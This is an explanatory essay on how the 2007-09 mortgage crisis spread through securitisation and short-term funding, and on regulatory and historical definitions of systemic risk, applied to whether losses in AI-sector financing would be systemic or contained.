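# The 2008 mortgage crisis as a test of whether losses in a concentrated sector are systemic or contained, applied to AI financing

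## How the mortgage collapse of 2007 to 2009 unfolded

The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 began with defaults on American home loans and became the most severe since the Great Depression. Many borrowers with poor credit histories stopped paying mortgages they could not afford. Banks, funds and insurers on both sides of the Atlantic had bought, insured or borrowed against bonds that depended on those payments. By September 2008, few of these firms could tell which of the others were still solvent, and lending between them nearly stopped. The American government rescued some of the largest financial firms, but not the investment bank Lehman Brothers. The country still fell into a deep recession.

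The losses on mortgages were small relative to the world's wealth, and the financial system had kept working after a larger fall in share prices between 2000 and 2002. So size alone does not determine whether a loss is systemic or contained. A loss is systemic if it impairs lending, payments or other financial services widely enough to damage the whole economy. It is contained if the owners and lenders who took the risk absorb it while those services continue. The same question now arises about the borrowing that pays for data centres, chips and companies in artificial intelligence (AI). Any comparison with 2008 depends on who owed what to whom, and how soon payment was due.

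### From a home loan to a bond made of bonds

A household with a weak credit record might have borrowed $300,000 in 2006 to buy a house in California. Lenders call such a loan subprime. They made $600 billion of them that year, 23.5 per cent of all new mortgages, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the causes of the crisis. Often the interest rate could rise after a few years, and the household counted on refinancing before then, which worked while the house was gaining value.

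New Century, of Irvine, California, was at one time the second-largest subprime lender in the country, according to the Commission. It ran on short-term borrowing, so it had to sell its loans quickly to repay its creditors and lend again. *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit* (Ashcraft and Schuermann, 2008) uses a pool of New Century's loans from 2006 to show what typically happened next. An investment bank buys a few thousand loans and passes them to a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate legal entity that exists only to own them and borrow against them. The SPV raises money by selling mortgage-backed securities (MBS), bonds whose interest and principal come from the households' monthly mortgage payments.

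The SPV divides its debt into tranches, slices that bear losses in a fixed order. Suppose the pool is worth 100, and the SPV has sold an equity slice of 5, a middle slice of 15 and a senior slice of 80. If borrowers who owe 20 default and the sale of their houses recovers half of that, the pool loses 10. The equity slice takes the first 5, and its owners lose everything. The middle slice takes the other 5, a third of its value, and the senior slice loses nothing.

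| Loss on a pool of 100 | Equity slice of 5 | Middle slice of 15 | Senior slice of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | loses 4 | loses nothing | loses nothing |
| 10 | loses all 5 | loses 5, a third | loses nothing |
| 20 | loses all 5 | loses all 15 | loses nothing |
| 30 | loses all 5 | loses all 15 | loses 10, an eighth |

In general, a slice starts to bear losses when the pool has lost *A* and has nothing left when the pool has lost *D*. If the pool loses *L*, the slice loses *L* − *A*, with a minimum of zero and a maximum of *D* − *A*. For the middle slice, *A* is 5 and *D* is 20. Real deals had more slices and some extra protection against losses, but the slices took losses in the same order.

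The arrangement turns doubtful loans into a large amount of debt that looks very safe and a small amount that is clearly risky. Credit rating agencies, the firms that grade bonds for investors, gave the senior slices their top grade, AAA. The equity slice went to investors who wanted a high return and knew the risk. The middle slice was harder to sell, so banks gathered the middle slices of many pools into a second SPV and issued a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), a bond built from slices of other bonds. The CDO had its own equity, middle and senior slices, and the agencies rated much of the senior slice AAA, although every pool beneath it depended on American house prices. Some banks then made CDOs out of other CDOs.

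The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that brokers, lenders and banks all believed they could pass their risk to the next buyer at a moment's notice, and that none had enough of their own money at stake. Investors around the world did buy the bonds, but the firms that created them kept much of the supposedly safest securities. Merrill Lynch's top managers found out late that their investment bank was holding billions of dollars of "super-senior" mortgage securities, the slices that rank above even AAA. The chief executive of Citigroup, one of the largest American banks, told the inquiry that a big holding of highly rated mortgage bonds would not "have excited my attention".

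### Insurance, and the short-term money behind the bonds

An investor who wanted protection against default could buy a credit default swap (CDS), a contract in which the buyer pays a regular premium and the seller owes a large sum if a borrower or bond defaults. Banks that held CDOs had a clear reason to buy this protection. The best-known seller was American International Group (AIG), an insurance company, and no regulator had made it set aside capital against the protection it sold.

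Swaps also let banks build CDOs that contained no mortgages. In these synthetic CDOs, investors in effect sold insurance on existing mortgage bonds and collected the premiums, while someone on the other side bet that the bonds would fail. Several such bets could be made on the same bond, so a loss of 10 on the bond might mean total losses of 40 for those who had bet on it. The bets cancel out on paper because one side gains what the other loses, but they do damage when the losing side cannot pay.

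The money to hold all this came largely from loans that fell due very soon. In a repo, the borrower sells securities and promises to buy them back shortly afterwards, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. It is a short loan with the securities as collateral. Investment banks such as Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers borrowed this way, as did hedge funds and mortgage lenders. The lenders were institutions with spare cash, among them money market funds, which savers and companies treat almost as bank accounts. Those funds also bought asset-backed commercial paper, short-term IOUs from SPVs that used the proceeds to hold mortgages, MBS and other loans. Banks had set up many of these vehicles. In the summer of 2007 such paper was more than half of all American commercial paper, the market in which large companies borrow for days or weeks at a time. (What happens when these lenders leave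 is a subject of its own.)

### House prices turn

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff report *The Mortgage Crisis* (2010) describes how home prices began a steep fall in 2006 and mortgage defaults rose sharply from 2007. The two are closely connected because households that could not afford their payments had previously sold the house or borrowed again on its higher value, and they could no longer do either once prices stopped rising.

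The collapse hit subprime lenders first. The Commission found that in early 2007, the banks backing these lenders and the buyers of their commercial paper stopped funding them. Repo lenders became reluctant to accept subprime loans or bonds as collateral and insisted on shorter and shorter terms, down to a single day.

On 28 March 2007, Ben Bernanke, chairman of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, told Congress's Joint Economic Committee that the effect of the subprime problems on the broader economy and financial markets "seems likely to be contained" (Bernanke, 2007, *The economic outlook*). New Century filed for bankruptcy five days later.

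Bernanke hedged this judgment with "at this juncture" and based it on evidence. Delinquencies had climbed on variable-rate subprime loans, which made up slightly less than 10 per cent of outstanding mortgages. Borrowers with good credit were still paying, as were fixed-rate borrowers of every kind. Employment was growing, and companies had strong balance sheets. He also warned that housing might fall further than he expected and that the weakness might spread to jobs and consumer spending. Both of these risks ran through households. The crisis instead spread from mortgage bonds to the firms that had borrowed against them overnight, a route his testimony did not mention.

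Warning signs of the crisis were public, but officials did not know which firms would bear the losses. The Federal Reserve had unrivalled access to economic data, high-level contacts in financial firms and a large staff of economists, as Golub, Kaya and Reay point out in *The Federal Reserve in the Run-Up to the 2008 Financial Crisis*. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission lists warning signs that include the explosion of risky lending, widespread reports of abusive loans, and the rapid growth of repo and of derivatives (contracts, such as the CDS, whose value depends on something else). Officials believed that securitisation, the business of turning loans into bonds, had spread the risk thinly, when it was in fact concentrated in a few large firms. The Treasury did not grasp the full condition of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac until August 2008, weeks before it took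 them over. A month before Lehman Brothers failed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still asking what exposures Lehman's derivatives had created.

Peter Wallison, a member of the Commission, thought this kind of blame was too easy. In *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Dissenting Statement*, Wallison (2011) objected that the inquiry had interviewed hundreds of financial experts, and it was not clear that any of them had been confident enough of a crisis to bet real money on one. That is a reasonable defence of Bernanke's forecast, but a weaker one of the supervisors, because the bad lending was visible and nobody in authority had worked out which firms would fail because of it.

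The slump also proved wider than it first appeared. It had seemed limited to certain states and to subprime loans, according to the history kept by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits. Then home prices fell nationwide. When Bernanke returned to the Joint Economic Committee a year after his testimony, Senator Charles Schumer said the trouble had turned out to be a contagion. Testifying to the Commission in 2010 as Federal Reserve chairman, Bernanke drew a more useful distinction between the triggers of the crisis, above all the prospect of losses on subprime loans, and the vulnerabilities, the weaknesses in the financial system and its regulation that amplified the first shock. In his 2007 testimony, he had underestimated the trigger and said little about the vulnerabilities.

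### From two hedge funds to the sale of Bear Stearns

Bear Stearns, the smallest of the five big Wall Street investment banks, managed two hedge funds that had invested borrowed money in mortgage securities. On 7 June 2007 it stopped investors from withdrawing from one of them, according to the chronology in the Minneapolis Fed's *Post-Crisis Use of Financial Market Data in Bank Supervision* (2012). Later that month it pledged up to $3.2 billion to save one of the funds. In mid-July it reported that one had lost more than 90 per cent of its value and the other virtually all its investors' capital, according to McGraw Hill's *Time Line of the Financial Crisis*. It liquidated both on 31 July. Repo lenders had caused much of the damage by withdrawing their funding. When the Federal Reserve discussed the collapse, the prevailing view was that the two funds were "relatively unique", although many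 others held the same kind of bonds.

The crisis reached Europe next, when IKB, a German bank that lent to medium-sized companies, revealed subprime losses at the end of July and needed a rescue. On 9 August BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, froze three funds because it could not value the subprime assets inside them. *Lenders Of The Last Resort's Last Resort* (Peel, 2007) reported the next day that the funds held about €1.6 billion, roughly a quarter of one per cent of the €600 billion that the bank managed. The freeze mattered despite the small sum because a large and respectable bank had announced that it could not price these bonds, and anyone who had lent against similar ones had to wonder what the collateral was worth.

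Writers still disagree about when the crisis began. *Looking back the financial crisis began 10 years ago this week* (Money and Banking, 2017) lists the peak of house prices in mid-2006, the shortage of short-term funding in late 2007 and Lehman's bankruptcy in September 2008 as possible starting points, but dates the crisis from 9 August 2007. That date is defensible because from that week the trouble was no longer confined to subprime lenders. American asset-backed commercial paper shrank by $238 billion, or 20 per cent, in the five weeks to mid-September, according to National Bank Financial figures reported by Investment Executive. Interest rates on loans between banks also rose.

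Central banks responded by making loans cheaper and easier to get. The New York Fed's *Financial Turmoil Timeline* records the sequence. On 10 August, the Federal Reserve said it was ready to lend to banks. On 13 September, the Bank of England made an emergency loan to Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, which the government nationalised five months later. The Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 5.25 to 4.75 per cent on 18 September. Citigroup then took the first of a string of large write-downs by major banks, and in November it raised $7.5 billion from the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a state investment fund. In December, the Federal Reserve began auctioning 28-day loans to banks, starting with $20 billion, and agreed to supply the European and Swiss central banks with dollars for their own banks. By the end of January 2008, it had cut its main rate to 3 per cent.

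None of this saved Bear Stearns. The bank had moved much of its borrowing into repo, which its managers and lenders believed was a safe and durable source of money. Only days before the bank collapsed, Christopher Cox, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), had expressed "comfort about the capital cushions" at the big investment banks, which the SEC supervised. On 13 March 2008 Bear Stearns reported that its liquid assets had fallen by $15 billion, or 88 per cent. The next day the Federal Reserve lent to it through JPMorgan Chase. On 16 March JPMorgan agreed to buy it for $2 a share, or $236 million in all, and eight days later raised the price to $10 a share, or $1.2 billion, according to Benefits Canada.

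The sale calmed investors for a while. In mid-2008 the crisis still looked like "a significant but fairly mild financial disruption" (*Over the Cliff*, 2024). Some of the calm may have come from a belief, which Wallison attributes to the Bear Stearns rescue, that no large firm would now fail. He argues that this belief made the shock of September worse.

### September 2008

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were private companies with a public purpose. They bought mortgages from lenders or guaranteed them, and investors assumed the government would back their debts. On 13 July 2008, two days after the FDIC took over the failed mortgage bank IndyMac, the Federal Reserve authorised emergency lending to both companies. On 7 September the government put them into conservatorship, a form of state control that keeps a company running.

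Attention moved to Lehman Brothers, which had worried officials since the spring, when Donald Kohn, vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Bernanke that some institutional investors thought its failure was only a matter of time. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the two main concerns were Lehman's property investments and its dependence on short-term funding. Its holdings of real estate and related securities were worth more than four times its equity (the owners' own money), so a fall of less than a quarter in their value would have left the owners with nothing. Lehman lost $2.8 billion in the second quarter of 2008, and on 10 September it announced a loss of $3.9 billion for the third.

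According to the New York Fed chronology, ten banks created a $70 billion fund on Sunday 14 September to lend to one another. On Monday Lehman filed for bankruptcy. Whether the authorities could or should have rescued it remains in dispute. The same day Merrill Lynch agreed to a sale to Bank of America for $50 billion, and all three major rating agencies downgraded AIG. The downgrades obliged AIG to give the holders of its credit default swaps additional cash that it did not have. On Tuesday 16 September the Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion.

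Also on that Tuesday, the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund that had bought Lehman's short-term debt, "broke the buck", meaning its shares were no longer worth the one dollar savers expected to get back. Investors began to pull money out of other funds the next day. Those funds were large buyers of commercial paper, so the run spread the crisis from finance to ordinary businesses. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Crisis and Panic* quotes Harvey Miller, the bankruptcy lawyer for Lehman's estate, as recalling that the biggest corporations in America thought they were finished when the commercial paper market collapsed. The extra interest that banks charged one another for the risk of default peaked that autumn. On 19 September the Treasury guaranteed money market funds.

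Two days later, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies supervised by the Federal Reserve, which left none of the five big investment banks of 2007 in its old form. On 25 September regulators closed Washington Mutual, a large mortgage lender and savings bank, and JPMorgan bought its banking business. That month, ten large financial firms failed, nearly failed or changed their legal structure.

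### The rescue and the recession

On 19 September, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson called for a government plan to buy troubled assets from financial firms. The House of Representatives voted it down ten days later, then passed a revised version, the Troubled Asset Relief Program, on 3 October. The program's first large use was to add capital to banks rather than to buy assets. On 14 October the Treasury announced that it would provide $250 billion, and nine of the largest banks agreed to accept capital. The FDIC insured the senior debt of regulated banks the same day. Ireland had already guaranteed the deposits of its six largest banks, and central banks in Europe, Canada and China had joined the Federal Reserve in cutting interest rates.

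The Federal Reserve meanwhile lent to a much wider range of borrowers. At the end of September it doubled the amount it would lend to foreign central banks, to $620 billion. In October it set up a facility to buy commercial paper, and on 16 December it cut its main interest rate to between zero and 0.25 per cent. Citigroup needed a second round of support in November, and Bank of America in January 2009. In February bank regulators introduced a "stress test", an estimate of each big bank's losses in a worse recession, and they published the results on 7 May.

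The National Bureau of Economic Research, the private body that dates American business cycles, declared on 1 December 2008 that a recession had begun a year earlier. It lasted until June 2009. *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, the dissent by Commission members Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, describes a slowing economy and a mild recession up to August 2008, while three large American institutions failed. The severe contraction in lending and hiring started in the last quarter of the year, after the panic. Before the panic, a year of falling house prices and mortgage losses had produced an ordinary downturn. This sequence is what one would expect if the failure of the financial system did more harm than the mortgage losses themselves, but it does not prove that the panic caused everything that came later, since house prices were still falling.

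When the Commission reported in January 2011, about four million families had lost their homes to foreclosure. Another four and a half million were in the foreclosure process or seriously behind on their payments.

### What the Commission found, and who disagreed

The Commission in effect delivered three reports, as the R Street Institute (2018), a Washington think tank, has pointed out. The six Democratic appointees voted for the majority report. Three of the four Republican appointees signed a joint dissent, and the fourth, Wallison, wrote a separate one.

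The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the crisis was avoidable. It puts much of the blame on regulators who did not use their powers. The Federal Reserve could have set prudent standards for mortgages, and the SEC could have made the investment banks hold more capital. The majority also blames managers who took risks they did not understand, heavy borrowing (much of it overnight and some of it hidden), and a breakdown of ethics in lending. It faults the government for creating uncertainty among investors by rescuing Bear Stearns, letting Lehman fail and then rescuing AIG. It also singles out the mortgage pipeline, derivatives and credit ratings. The majority found that cheap money need not have caused a crisis, and that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac contributed but were not a primary cause. It also found that the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that requires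 banks to serve the poorer districts where they take deposits, was not a significant factor.

Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas thought this was more a list of bad events than an explanation. "When everything is important, nothing is," they wrote. They argued mainly by comparing America with other countries. Britain, Spain, Australia, France and Ireland also had housing bubbles, some of them larger than America's, and several of these countries made little use of American-style securitisation. Big financial firms also failed in Germany, Iceland and Britain under different and often stricter rules, which American deregulation cannot explain. The three instead began with a credit bubble common to America and Europe, which grew as China, other developing countries and the oil exporters lent out their surplus savings. They left open whether the Federal Reserve fed the boom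 by holding interest rates too low, and economists have not settled the question, as Federal Reserve History's *The Great Recession and Its Aftermath* shows.

The dissenters' list of ten essential causes distinguishes contagion from a common shock, a difference the majority report tends to blur. Contagion occurs when one firm's failure inflicts losses on the firms that had lent to it or traded with it. A common shock occurs when unconnected firms fail at about the same time because they made the same bad bet. The dissenters find both in 2008. Policymakers feared contagion when they rescued the most entangled firms, but many institutions were short of capital because they had all bought housing risk. In the dissenters' view, that concentration is how "large but seemingly manageable mortgage losses" brought down large institutions.

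Wallison rejected nearly all of this. He argued that federal housing policy was the one cause without which the crisis would not have happened. In his account, the policy had since 1992 pressed Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and others to lend to people on lower incomes, which lowered lending standards everywhere. His colleague Edward Pinto counted 27 million subprime and other risky mortgages by 2007, half of all mortgages in the country. Housing bubbles had burst in the United States in the late 1970s and late 1980s without a financial crisis, and Wallison argued that the difference this time was the quality of the loans. He considered derivatives a distraction. The inquiry found no sign that Lehman's failure to honour its contracts caused significant losses at any other firm, and AIG was the only company known to have failed because of the swaps it had sold.

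His point about derivatives is a strong objection to the looser claims about interconnection. The rest of his argument depends heavily on his count of 27 million risky loans, as the Center for American Progress, a think tank on the other side of American politics, has objected. The count includes a great many loans that performed much better than subprime. The majority report found that, among borrowers with similarly low credit scores, loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had bought or guaranteed were far less likely to be seriously delinquent than loans in private securities. The bonds that the two companies issued also roughly kept their value throughout, so they cannot have depleted the capital of Merrill Lynch or Citigroup. Even *Dissent from the Majority Report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (Wallison, 2011), a presentation he gave that May, helps his critics a little.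 It attributes 7.8 million of the 27 million loans, or 29 per cent, to private lenders and Wall Street, but $1.9 trillion of the $4.6 trillion owed, or 41 per cent. Wallison can reply that defaults on the other loans pushed down house prices for everyone, including the borrowers behind the private bonds. Some of that surely happened, but it is hard to say how much.

Both the majority and the three dissenters faulted the mortgage lenders and the way banks turned their loans into bonds, as PBS reported in *Financial crisis commission strikes some common ground* when the reports came out. In 2005, 68 per cent of the "option ARM" loans from Countrywide and Washington Mutual required little or no proof of income. These mortgages let borrowers choose to pay so little that their debt grew. The commissioners disagreed about why such loans did so much harm beyond the lenders that made them. By Wallison's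 account, anyone examining a later boom should look first at the quality of the loans and at any government policy that had lowered it. The other nine commissioners would find it just as urgent to know which firms would bear the losses and how soon those firms' own lenders could demand repayment.

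## What regulators and historians count as systemic

When American officials chose which firms to rescue in 2008, they had no agreed definition of a systemic loss. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, asked for guidelines in April 2009. The response came that October from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators. The three bodies reported that most G20 members still had no formal definition and proposed one.

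The IMF, BIS and FSB's *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) defines systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services that is "caused by an impairment of all or parts of the financial system" and has "the potential to have serious negative consequences for the real economy", which means production, jobs and spending outside finance. A sharp rise in the cost of a service counts as a disruption, even if the service is still available. The first shock may come from outside finance, as it did when American house prices fell.

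### Large losses, recessions and crashes

A large loss can leave the financial system unharmed. If savers own shares outright and the price halves, they are much poorer, but they have no loan on the shares to default on. If a bank bought the same shares with borrowed money, the loss can leave it unable to repay its lenders.

A deep recession can also have causes other than a systemic crisis. In 1981 and 1982 the Federal Reserve held interest rates very high to bring down inflation, and American unemployment rose above 10 per cent. This deliberate policy made credit far more expensive, and the real economy suffered. The episode was not systemic under the definition, which requires that some part of the financial system has stopped working properly.

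Stock-market crashes are the hardest of the three to separate. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by more than a fifth, and no recession followed. The IMF, BIS and FSB write in a footnote that a collapse in asset prices can make people poorer and reduce their spending, but is systemic only if it disrupts a financial service, for instance by weakening banks so much that they lend less. The 1987 crash came closer to causing such a disruption than the lack of a recession suggests. Payments to the clearing houses that settle trades ran late, and the Federal Reserve encouraged banks to keep lending to brokers.

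By this definition, a collapse in AI shares could cut household spending and data-centre construction enough to cause a recession without being systemic. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Lower interest rates or more public spending can help offset a fall in demand, while a bank that has lost its capital needs new capital or an orderly closure.

### Size, substitutes and links

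The 2009 guidance gives regulators three criteria for judging how much damage a firm or market could do. The first is size, measured by the volume of financial services it provides. The second is substitutability, or how easily others could provide the same services if it failed. A clearing house may owe little to anyone and still be critical because every trade passes through it. The third is interconnectedness, which depends on the number of a firm's links to other firms and the amount at stake in each.

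Several small firms can together do as much damage as a large one if they have similar business models or hold similar assets, because they then tend to fail at the same time. The two Bear Stearns hedge funds would have scored low on size, but they held the same kind of bonds as many others.

Leverage, maturity mismatch and complexity are contributing factors that indicate how easily a firm could get into trouble. Leverage also helps spread the trouble, since an investor who has borrowed heavily must sell after a smaller fall in prices. The IMF, BIS and FSB suggest grading each firm from A to E on the main criteria and then using judgment to set the threshold for "systemic". Whether a firm counts as systemic can change with the economy, because the failure of even a minor firm may start a wider loss of confidence when other firms are already weak.

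An assessment that depends on circumstances and judgment is hard to prove wrong. It can also be hard to make. In the survey behind the FSB's *Guidance* (2009), six countries declined to rank the factors that make a firm systemic because they found any assessment before the event too difficult. The three organisations had a reason to avoid a precise rule, though, because firms could arrange their business to stay just outside it, or just inside it if they hoped for a rescue.

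The guidance is forward-looking, since it is intended mainly for use in normal times. It covers financial firms, markets and infrastructure, so it does not rate chip makers or data-centre operators. Regulators could still apply it to the banks and funds that lend to such companies, and to the bond markets where those companies borrow.

### Scoring the largest banks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets common standards for bank regulators, turned similar criteria into a score. Its *Global systemically important banks* gives each of five categories a 20 per cent weight: size, cross-border business, interconnectedness, substitutability and complexity. The score uses thirteen indicators across these categories. Size has only one, the bank's total exposures, while complexity has three, including the value of assets that trade so rarely that the bank has to estimate their price.

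For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's amount by the total for a sample that includes the world's 75 largest banks, then multiplies by 10,000:

indicator score = 10,000 × (the bank's amount ÷ the sample's total)

A bank with 3 per cent of the sample's exposures, 2 per cent of its cross-border business and 1 per cent of each of the other three categories would have category scores of 300, 200, 100, 100 and 100. Its overall score would be their average, 160. Any bank above the cutoff of 130 counts as globally systemically important and must hold extra capital. Supervisors can add a bank that scores lower, but the Committee expects them to do so only rarely.

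The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published its latest list of global systemically important banks on 25 November 2026. The Chinese news outlet 第一财经 (Yicai) reported in *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026) that the list contained the same 29 banks as the year before. JPMorgan Chase was alone in the fourth of five groups, and the fifth and highest was empty. BNP Paribas moved up to the third group, and the Japanese bank MUFG moved down to the first. Banks in the first group must hold extra capital equal to 1 per cent of their risk-weighted assets, and those in the third must hold 2 per cent.

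The score measures how much harm a bank's failure would do. The Committee deliberately left out how likely the failure is, so a cautious bank and a reckless one can have the same score. Each indicator is a share of a total, so no score would change if every bank in the sample doubled its exposures. The size indicator also treats $100 billion lent to one industry the same as $100 billion spread over fifty. An unchanged list is therefore no evidence that bank lending to AI companies is small or safe. The sample excludes those companies and the private-credit funds that lend to them, so their debts affect the scores only through the banks that hold them.

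### American rules for companies that are not banks

A test confined to banks would have missed the insurer AIG. In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. The Council can designate a non-bank financial company for Federal Reserve supervision if at least two-thirds of the voting members, including the chair, find that the company's distress or activities could threaten the country's financial stability.

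The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), a proposal to rewrite its guidance, describes four channels through which trouble can spread. Each has an example from 2007 and 2008.

| Channel | How the damage spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Lenders, investors and trading partners lose money when the company defaults or its assets lose value | The Reserve Primary Fund lost money on Lehman's debt |
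| Asset liquidation | Rapid sales push down prices and hurt others who hold or borrow against similar assets | The Bear Stearns hedge funds had to sell mortgage bonds as their lenders withdrew |
| Critical function or service | Customers lose a service that nobody else can provide at a similar price and quantity | Companies that relied on commercial paper lost their main buyers, the money market funds |
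| Contagion | Investors abandon firms that look similar, even if those firms have no dealings with the failed company | Investors left other money market funds after the Reserve Primary Fund's loss |

What the three dissenters on the inquiry commission called contagion is closer to the Council's exposure channel.

Congress limited designation to financial companies. Under eCFR's *Definitions Relating to Title I of the Dodd-Frank Act (Regulation PP)* (2013), at least 85 per cent of a company's revenues or assets must be financial. Hyperscalers such as Amazon and Microsoft, which earn most of their money from selling goods, software and computing, fall far short of that. Lending and investing for others both count as financial, so a private-credit fund that finances hyperscalers could qualify. In principle, so could a special purpose vehicle that owns a data centre and leases it out, but only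 if the lease works much like a loan and the rent repays most of the building's cost.

The Council must also look for risks that arise outside finance. It can ask the regulators of banks, insurers and funds to act on such a risk without designating any firm. For a concentrated AI sector with many different lenders, this power looks more useful than designation, although the Council's formal recommendations to regulators are not binding.

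### MetLife and the changing threshold

The Council designated four companies between 2013 and 2014: AIG, the lending business of General Electric, and the insurers Prudential and MetLife. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington struck down its designation for three reasons. The Council had not assessed how vulnerable MetLife was to distress, although its 2012 guidance had committed it to do so. It had assumed that MetLife's distress would harm other firms but had not estimated their losses. It had also refused to consider what designation would cost the company. The government appealed but dropped the case in 2018, and the last of the other three companies lost its designation that year.

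Requiring estimated losses seems right, because without them almost any large financial company could look systemic. It is harder to defend a test of how likely the company is to get into trouble. The firms that failed in September 2008 had looked safe to most investors two years earlier, and a regulator relying on market prices in 2006 would have passed over them. The Basel Committee left likelihood out of its scores.

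The Council's guidance has since changed with each administration. In 2019, under President Trump, the Council said it would first try to address risky activities across the market and would consider individual companies only if that failed. It also promised to weigh costs against benefits and to assess the likelihood of distress, two steps that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) connects with the MetLife ruling. In November 2023, under President Biden, the Council dropped all three commitments. It defined a threat to stability as anything that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support economic activity.

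A reversal began on 11 December 2025, when agency staff presented possible revisions to the Council, according to regreport.info's *Regulators consider revisions to guidance for determining nonbank financial firms* (2025). The Council published its proposal on 25 March 2026 and took comments until 14 May, according to Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026). The proposal would restore all three commitments of 2019. It would also raise the threshold for designation to a threat great enough to inflict "severe damage on the broader U.S. economy". A company under review would first get a chance to fix the problem, generally within 180 days. The Council accepts that these steps may delay its response to a threat that designation would have dealt with better.

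The Council would add two items to its list of vulnerabilities that matter for AI. The first is asset valuations, because a sharp fall in the price of one class of assets can cause large losses for its holders, especially those with concentrated portfolios. This would cover highly priced AI shares and the loans that depend on them. The second is "impediments to economic growth and economic security", on the reasoning that burdensome regulation can slow growth and so weaken stability. This addition blurs the definition, because slow growth, even when a bad rule causes it, is not an impairment of the financial system, and the 2009 guidance carefully distinguished the two.

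On 15 July 2026 the Council was still working to complete the guidance, according to the U.S. Treasury (2026), and it discussed how AI might affect capital markets at the same meeting. On 29 September Treasury staff told the Council that the financial system remained resilient. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) does not mention a final version of the guidance.

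Regulators have not designated any company as systemic in over a decade, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight (2026) found that the committee responsible for designations had not met in the five years under review, although its charter requires quarterly meetings. The explanation was that nobody had selected a company for it to consider. American law thus has a forward-looking test for non-banks, but regulators have little recent experience of applying it.

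### How historians identify a crisis

Historians define systemic crises in hindsight, mainly to group similar past episodes, though those in one tradition also try to describe the danger while it is building.

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger set out the best-known account of how financial crises develop in *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (1978), drawing on the economist Hyman Minsky. A boom starts with a displacement, an event such as a new technology or the end of a war that creates new chances for profit. Credit expands and prices rise. In the euphoria that follows, people buy assets mainly to resell them. Then some investors take their profits, borrowers run short of money, and distress can turn into a panic in which everyone tries to sell.

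Minsky classified borrowers by how they expect to repay. A "hedge" borrower can pay the interest and repay the loan from income. A "speculative" borrower can pay the interest but has to take out a new loan when the old one falls due. A "Ponzi" borrower cannot pay even the interest without borrowing more or selling assets that have risen in price. Minsky argued that long periods of prosperity shift an economy from hedge borrowing towards the other two kinds. Subprime households that depended on refinancing were Ponzi borrowers in this sense.

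These categories apply to any borrower, so they suit a sector of non-financial companies better than the official tests do. An analyst can check whether a data-centre company's customers pay it enough to cover its interest, and whether those payments will also repay the debt. But the stages of a boom do not separate systemic losses from contained ones. The internet boom of the late 1990s went through displacement, euphoria and a crash, and banks kept lending afterwards. Many of the companies that failed had raised their money by selling shares, so they did not have to repay their investors. AI clearly qualifies as a displacement, but so do many technologies whose booms ended without a banking crisis.

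Luc Laeven and Fabian Valencia, economists who compiled a worldwide list of crises at the IMF, use a stricter rule. In *Systemic Banking Crises Database* (2013), they count a banking crisis as systemic if it meets two conditions. The banking system must show significant distress, in the form of runs, losses or bank closures. The government must also intervene on a significant scale, which normally means at least three of six measures:

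- heavy emergency lending to banks
- costly restructuring of banks
- nationalisation of important banks
- large guarantees of bank debts
- large purchases of bank assets
- a freeze on deposits or a compulsory bank holiday

If the losses are severe enough, for example if a fifth of all loans have gone bad, distress alone is sufficient.

The second condition makes the rule easy to apply to old cases, because governments leave records of their actions. It also makes the label depend partly on politics. If two countries have equal bank losses, the one that rescues its banks quickly may enter the list years before the one that waits. The rule cannot serve as a warning, because a crisis qualifies only after the authorities have acted or the losses have become enormous. The rule also covers only banks, so a collapse in AI financing would qualify only if it damaged them.

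Matthew Baron, Emil Verner and Wei Xiong looked for a measure that does not depend on what governments do. *Banking Crises Without Panics* (2021) uses bank share prices in 46 countries from 1870 to 2016 and defines a crash as a fall of more than 30 per cent in a year. They found that lending and output tended to fall substantially after such crashes, even when depositors and other creditors did not panic. The result held after they allowed for movements in other companies' shares. Large falls in bank shares usually came before panics, which suggests that panics result from earlier losses and then make them worse.

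This finding means that looking only for runs is not enough. A bank whose creditors cannot withdraw their money may avoid a panic, but it will still lend less if it has lost much of its capital. Share prices are also available every day, long before a government acts, but they reflect only the losses that investors have noticed, and they don't cover lenders without listed shares, including many private-credit funds. For a non-financial sector, it is useful to compare its share prices with those of its lenders. When technology shares collapsed between 2000 and 2002, American bank shares had no comparable crash.

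The two dating methods give dates seven years apart for Japan. Share prices in Tokyo, including those of banks, fell by more than a third in 1990, and land prices soon followed. By the share-price measure, the trouble began that year. Laeven and Valencia date the systemic crisis to 1997. That November, a large bank, Hokkaido Takushoku, and a large securities firm, Yamaichi, collapsed, and a large-scale public rescue of the banks followed. In the years between, many Japanese banks kept lending to borrowers who could not repay, partly to avoid recording the losses.

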